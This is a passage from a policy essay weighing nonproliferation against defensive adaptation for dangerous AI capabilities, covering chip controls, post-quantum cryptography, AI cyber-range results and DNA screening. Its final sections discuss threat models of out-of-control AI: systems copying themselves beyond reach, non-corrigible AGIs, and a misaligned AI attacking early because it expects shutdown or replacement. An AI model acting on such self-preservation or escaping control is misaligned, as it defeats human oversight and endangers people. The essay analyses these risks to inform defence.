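Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to fissile material. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that nuclear weapons and AI both need a limited physical input, and that the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes tracking AI chips and preventing smuggling as part of a nonproliferation policy. But physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, while better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI capability.

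AI development is also partly visible to inspectors. Daley notes that they can identify data centres and their power supplies, and that an agreement could require owners to hand over records of how they used their chips. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) instead calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable", because developers can train models covertly and copy weights instantly. That seems too strong for the largest training runs, which need many chips at one site or several connected sites. It is more accurate for finished models, because a thief can copy stolen weights, unlike stolen uranium.

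The same paper argues that few countries have nuclear weapons because they cost billions of dollars, whereas frontier AI costs hundreds of millions and is getting cheaper. Kemp's figure of $20 million for a centrifuge plant makes this less convincing. A plant is only part of a weapons programme, but it costs much less than a leading AI model, and most countries that could have built one for weapons chose not to.

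The difference in motives matters more. Few governments have wanted a bomb badly enough to accept the consequences, while companies and governments worldwide want more capable AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that leading in AI brings prestige, so a country that holds back looks weak. Nuclear inspectors can also distinguish civilian programmes from military ones fairly clearly, according to the Bulletin article, but AI has no such dividing line. An inspector who finds a powerful general-purpose model learns very little about how its owner intends to use it.

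Tacit knowledge may protect the world less in future. Allison and Herzog expect AI models to teach some of the skills that slowed earlier weapons programmes. They also contrast commercial AI, which improves steadily, with detection methods, which improve mainly after a crisis. Montgomery is more sceptical. He expects governments to tighten controls when new ways to build nuclear weapons appear, as they have before, and thinks AI may help inspectors as much as it helps proliferators. His evidence comes from states that tried to build complicated hardware, so it applies more to AI that helps people make weapons than to AI that is dangerous in itself.

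AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear comparison as a guide to policy, arguing that it raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Still, the nuclear record shows that restraint can last for decades after a technology becomes affordable, if few actors want it. That is encouraging for an AI capability whose only use is mass killing, but much less so for a general-purpose system that is profitable until it goes wrong.

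### What a limited period is worth

The two models suggest that if many actors want a capability, governments may be able to enforce near-universal compliance only for a while. The value of restraint then depends mainly on how people use that time, as Carlsmith concluded about halts.

In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. If the leader pauses alone for a year and uses its chips to serve customers, the chance falls only to 71 per cent. If it spends the year on safety research instead, the chance falls to 29 per cent.

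These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone when the first country reaches the most advanced stage, for example because it can then defend the world against the other country's AI. Gan reports that a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe under this assumption, but a 79 per cent chance if the second country's AI remains as dangerous as before. The pause leads to a one-time correction only in the first case.

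Sharing safety research reduces the risk that remains when only the leader pauses. If the danger continues after the first arrival, a year's pause by the leader alone leaves a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe. That drops to 47 per cent if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. Sytsma would instead use the time to build defences and to control the things an attacker needs besides a model, because those may stay scarce after models have spread.

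## Defences that do not depend on everyone's compliance

Governments that can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability can use the delay to make the capability less harmful. If defenders get it first and fix the weaknesses it would expose, it matters much less who gets it later. People who take this view accept that costs fall and more actors gain access, but they reject step 5 of the argument, the assumption that no defence contains the failure.

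A defence that replaced compliance altogether would have to stop nearly every attempt. In the earlier example, each of 5,000 actors had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year in which it was unbound. If nobody complied, defenders would have to stop 99.9 per cent of attempts that would otherwise succeed to give the world a 78 per cent chance of surviving 50 years, the same chance as with 99.9 per cent compliance and no defence. Defence and compliance can also be combined. If 99 per cent of actors complied and defenders stopped 90 per cent of the remaining attempts, the chance would again be 78 per cent. Three defences that each stopped 90 per cent of attempts would give the same chance without any compliance, provided they failed independently.

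### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of the argument from falling costs. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that some people would try, and that a single attack could kill millions. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep such AI away from untrustworthy people indefinitely.

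Her reason is that a policy can aim at the frontier or at a fixed level of capability. Export controls on chips can reduce the number of actors who train the newest models, because training each one takes a huge cluster. But helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of capability, and export controls can't stop someone with a few chips from running an older model that has reached that level.

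She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains a little uranium. They would intrude on more and more people and still miss more bombs.

Toner would rather use the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments can lengthen the buffer at either end. Wide availability comes later if developers keep new models private for a while, and preparation can start sooner if researchers forecast a capability well, for example by running trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous biology. Many preparations need no AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment or planning how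 an economy would recover from a major cyberattack.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, gives a general framework for such measures. Most AI safety policy tries to influence which systems developers build and who gets them, which becomes harder as the number of developers grows. Adaptation means reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. People can discourage harmful use, stop attempts from causing harm, or limit the damage afterwards. For attacks on a power grid, this might mean prosecuting attackers, securing the control systems and installing backup generators. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep adapting as new threats appear. This capacity matters more than any single defence if the threats keep changing.

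The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think the pace of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. This could give defenders some time after a model is released, because attackers also have to learn how to use it. But slow change could equally work against defenders, since a criminal can download a model in a day, while a hospital may need years to replace old equipment.

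Non-proliferation, the alternative to resilience, also imposes large burdens. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists what it has taken for nuclear weapons: an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even then, governments could enforce it only because bombs need enriched uranium. A programme with the same burdens but no equivalent of uranium would achieve too little to justify them. This is a good reason to prefer defence where it works, but it doesn't show that defence will work against every threat.

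### Replacing weak cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and check each other's digital signatures. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A large quantum computer would break the most widely used systems, RSA and elliptic curves, so the US standards agency NIST has published "post-quantum" standards that rely on different problems. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

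On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards.

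Outsiders have had to guess which systems are weak. Tsai (2026) collects several reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, thinks common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed, and that RSA might serve as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed on the discovery, advises people to assume that it affects anything using elliptic curves or RSA.

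Someone who switches to a sound algorithm is safe from these attacks no matter how many people learn to carry them out. Nobody has to find the attackers, inspect their computers or persuade them to hold back.

Instead, those who run the systems have to comply. They have a selfish reason to do so, because an organisation that keeps weak encryption mainly endangers itself and its customers. A few large companies can also do much of the work for everyone else. Eight of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, backed a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), and many people will switch without noticing when their phone or browser updates. Equipment that nobody can update is harder to protect. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wants organisations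 to decide what to do about such equipment first, and quotes a security executive who expects critical infrastructure with little money or staff to struggle most.

How long the buffer will last is unclear, because the two companies have not published exactly when they made the discoveries and nobody has reported an attacker with the same knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had scheduled. Google's target is 2029, and an executive order this year moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third may well do the same. If open-weight models trail in this kind of mathematics by as little as they do in cyberattack, attackers could have the means well before 2029.

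Migration also comes too late for some data. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, the hospital takes three years to change its encryption, and attackers can break the old encryption five years from now. Records it sends just before the change will then be readable for the last eight of their ten years. Finishing two years sooner would reduce that to six years.

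This is a one-time fix only if the new standards last. In November, Anthropic shared separate results on lattices, the mathematical structures on which both ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, finds no practical threat. The new attack needs a large quantum computer, and even against the smallest versions of the standards it would take far more than 2^1000 operations, a number with over 300 digits. Older attacks need fewer operations, but they are still impractical.

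But the result does show that scaling up the standards in a certain way would add less security than expected. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will matter in practice. According to Otto, Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards over the long run." Anthropic had already weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that is a candidate for a future standard, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), although this did not affect any production system.

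CIRG still recommends switching now, because the old systems are easier to break. It also recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that their owners can replace a broken scheme quickly. If two schemes each had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing within a decade, an attacker would have only a 1 per cent chance of being able to break the combination. Each replacement is a one-time correction, but organisations need to stay ready to make the next one. This continuing requirement is fairly mild, since each organisation can meet it for itself.

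The worst case is that a broken algorithm has no replacement. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is already changing its cryptographic algorithms. He makes an exception if AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. Public-key cryptography might then be impossible, and computers would have to share secret keys in advance.

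### Network attacks and the patching race

Defenders against cyberattack have to find and fix many separate flaws, rather than replace a single algorithm. New software keeps adding more flaws, and AI has quickly improved at exploiting them in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for its 32 steps. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level. The simulated network was weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately included a way in.

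The institute then spent five months building a network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it the first time the institute tested them (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The figures for time and cost come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

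| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. At the median price, 10,000 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $1.7 million.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. One Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked recent updates. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended, and the models ran without the safeguards applied to public users. But real organisations often have neglected old systems that Zero Energy lacked, and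 the institute thinks larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

Irregular, a separate evaluator that tests models on real software and hardware, found less complete success. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" class. Well-secured targets can still resist the best models on some tasks.

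Developers have tried to give defenders more time to prepare by giving them the strongest abilities first. OpenAI gives a model its "Critical" cyber rating if, for example, it can attack hardened targets in new ways from only a general instruction. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when Astra reached that threshold, OpenAI said it would at first limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies thought AI could also help fix weaknesses that had built up over years, and called this period "the defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*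 (2026).

GLM-5.3 largely matched the abilities that Mythos Preview showed in April within about five months. It is less clear when an open-weight model will be able to break into a network like Zero Energy, since the institute has so far reported results for only three OpenAI models. The institute also cautioned in July that the usual lag of 4 to 7 months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jumps. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so if that lag holds, an open-weight model will match it between about March and June 2027.

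Whether a few months is enough depends on how fast people install fixes. If half of the organisations that still have a flaw fix it each month, 3 per cent remain exposed after five months. If it takes three months for the number to halve, 31 per cent remain exposed. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. Ament and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could turn a published fix into a working attack for about $1,000, so a public fix may shorten the buffer for anyone slow to install it.

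Software makers have to write each fix only once, which is a best-shot problem, but every organisation that uses the software has to install it. An organisation that doesn't may harm only itself, or it may give attackers control of something many others depend on, such as a water system or a widely used program. Keeping networks secure is therefore a continuing requirement, even though each flaw needs only one fix. But this requirement falls on defenders, who are easier to find than every possible attacker and have more reason to cooperate because they have something to protect.

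### Screening orders for DNA

Some defences against biological attacks apply when an attacker tries to get physical materials. Building a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence requires the matching DNA, and most laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies. These companies can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Toner lists screening among the measures governments could strengthen during the buffer.

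This shifts the burden of compliance from everyone who uses AI to the companies that sell DNA and the machines that make it. Regulators can find those companies, inspect them and fine them. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* says that controls on AI models fail once capable models run on local hardware. This approach still helps after those controls fail, because a supplier doesn't need to know which model, if any, helped a customer choose a sequence.

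Having fewer actors to watch reduces the weakest-link problem but does not eliminate it. Suppose that 95 of 100 suppliers screen their orders and that each catches 90 per cent of dangerous ones. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would succeed about 15 per cent of the time, but one who knew which five did not screen would always succeed. The last few suppliers to adopt screening therefore matter far more than their market share.

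Screening is a continuing requirement, because companies have to check every order and update their lists as biology advances. It also needs lasting political support. The rules that Toner mentions were part of President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Still, a rule for a hundred suppliers is much easier to maintain than one for millions of AI users.

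The buffer for known pathogens may have started some time ago. In 2025 Toner quoted OpenAI's finding that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and concluded that preparations should begin. Governments have had more than a year and a half of warning. The remaining buffer depends on how well open-weight models can now teach practical laboratory skills, which tests of cyber skills don't measure.

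Even perfect screening would not stop an attacker who already had a pathogen or could make DNA without a supplier, but other defences could reduce the harm. Toner suggests vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, better disease monitoring, and factories that can expand production quickly. These measures, and cleaner indoor air, would also help against natural pandemics, so they would be useful even if no attack ever came.

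### Byrnes's doubts about good AGIs

Toner's argument is about people who misuse AI, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape control. Societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools, but no experience with machines more capable than themselves. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) examines this second case. Byrnes argues that even if careful developers build powerful, well-behaved AGIs first, those AGIs may fail to protect the world from an out-of-control one that somebody else builds later.

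One reason is that attack may be easier than defence. Attackers are free to choose their method, as Tyre stressed, and defenders also have the harder job of keeping people alive, fed and reasonably free. Releasing a disease takes far less time than vaccinating 8 billion people. A weaker AI that attacks might therefore beat a stronger one that defends.

Defenders also have to obey the law and keep people's trust. To stop a rogue AI early, a good AGI might need to search private networks, disable other people's computers or act inside a foreign country. A responsible company would not let it do these things without permission, which many governments would refuse. The company might also doubt its own AGI and insist that people approve each important step. That is sensible while nobody can be sure the AGI is safe, but waiting for approval would delay the defence, and a rogue AI would not have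 the same delay.

Defenders also couldn't always rely on learning from failures, because some can't be undone. They can restore a hacked network from backups, but they can't bring back people killed by an engineered pandemic or recall an AI that has copied itself beyond their reach.

These problems lead Byrnes to consider much more extreme measures. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building an AGI, rely on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible (people could no longer correct them or shut them down), or build a massive defence system after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe. Byrnes thinks each might be technically possible but is unlikely to happen, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AGIs aggressively and partly because small mistakes could be disastrous. Forcible prevention would again mean a pivotal act or a permanent halt. AGIs that are not corrigible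 could act without waiting for human approval, but any flaw in their goals would be permanent. The defence system could be built only if some people survived the catastrophe.

### Whether the best-funded defenders stay ahead

The main reason to think Byrnes is too pessimistic is the performance effect, which means that the biggest spenders keep gaining new abilities as old ones get cheaper. If those leaders are responsible, their AI will always be better than everyone else's, and they can afford to run many more copies at once.

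The size of this lead depends on both the lag and the pace of progress. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a lag of L months means the leaders can handle tasks 2^(L/4.7) times as long, or 1.8 to 2.8 times as long for the measured lag of 4 to 7 months.

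Suppose, very roughly, that a defender needs k times an attacker's ability to stop an attack. The defender's lead in months must then be at least

4.7 × log₂(k)

Defenders need a lead of 4.7 months if k is 2, which is within the measured range, but nearly 16 months if k is 10, which is far more than they have. Task length is a crude measure of ability, and nobody knows k for attacks that have never happened. It probably differs by kind of attack. No realistic amount of ability would help an attacker read stolen messages protected by sound encryption.

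If the lag in months stays the same, faster progress makes the leaders' models better relative to everyone else's but gives defenders no more time to use them. Toner accepts that a newer model could help defend against attacks by older ones in some cases, but treats this as one part of using the buffer well. One of her readers added that "automation isn't automatic", because somebody has to prepare before a good model can protect anything. For example, a water plant has to install a model before it can benefit from it.

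Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks this problem would shrink along with the other limits on what AI can do. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario in which a superintelligence rapidly gains control of the physical world. If the strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest could install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings by then. He also imagines tiny air filters inside the body and a system that quickly prepares people's immune systems for each new pathogen.

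This is a good objection to any scenario in which attackers build at superhuman speed while defenders are still slowed by paperwork. It works less well against Byrnes. The second strongest AI could install the filters only if people gave it access to their homes and enough freedom to act quickly, which he expects responsible owners to withhold. The AI would also have to start before the attack, when most people may see no need.

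The performance effect does not reduce that reluctance, but early incidents might. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives reasons why a misaligned AI might act before it is strong enough to win. The AI may expect its developer to shut it down or replace it within months, so even a small chance of success looks better than waiting. It may misjudge its own strength, or want something much smaller than control of the world. Weak rogue systems could then appear before strong ones, while defenders still have the advantage, and governments would have evidence to justify giving defensive AI more freedom.

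The same reasoning makes such systems hard to deter, since an AI that expects to be deleted has little to lose. The first attempt would be a useful warning only if it did limited damage. A weak system that could get hold of a dangerous pathogen might do permanent harm even if it had no realistic chance of taking over.
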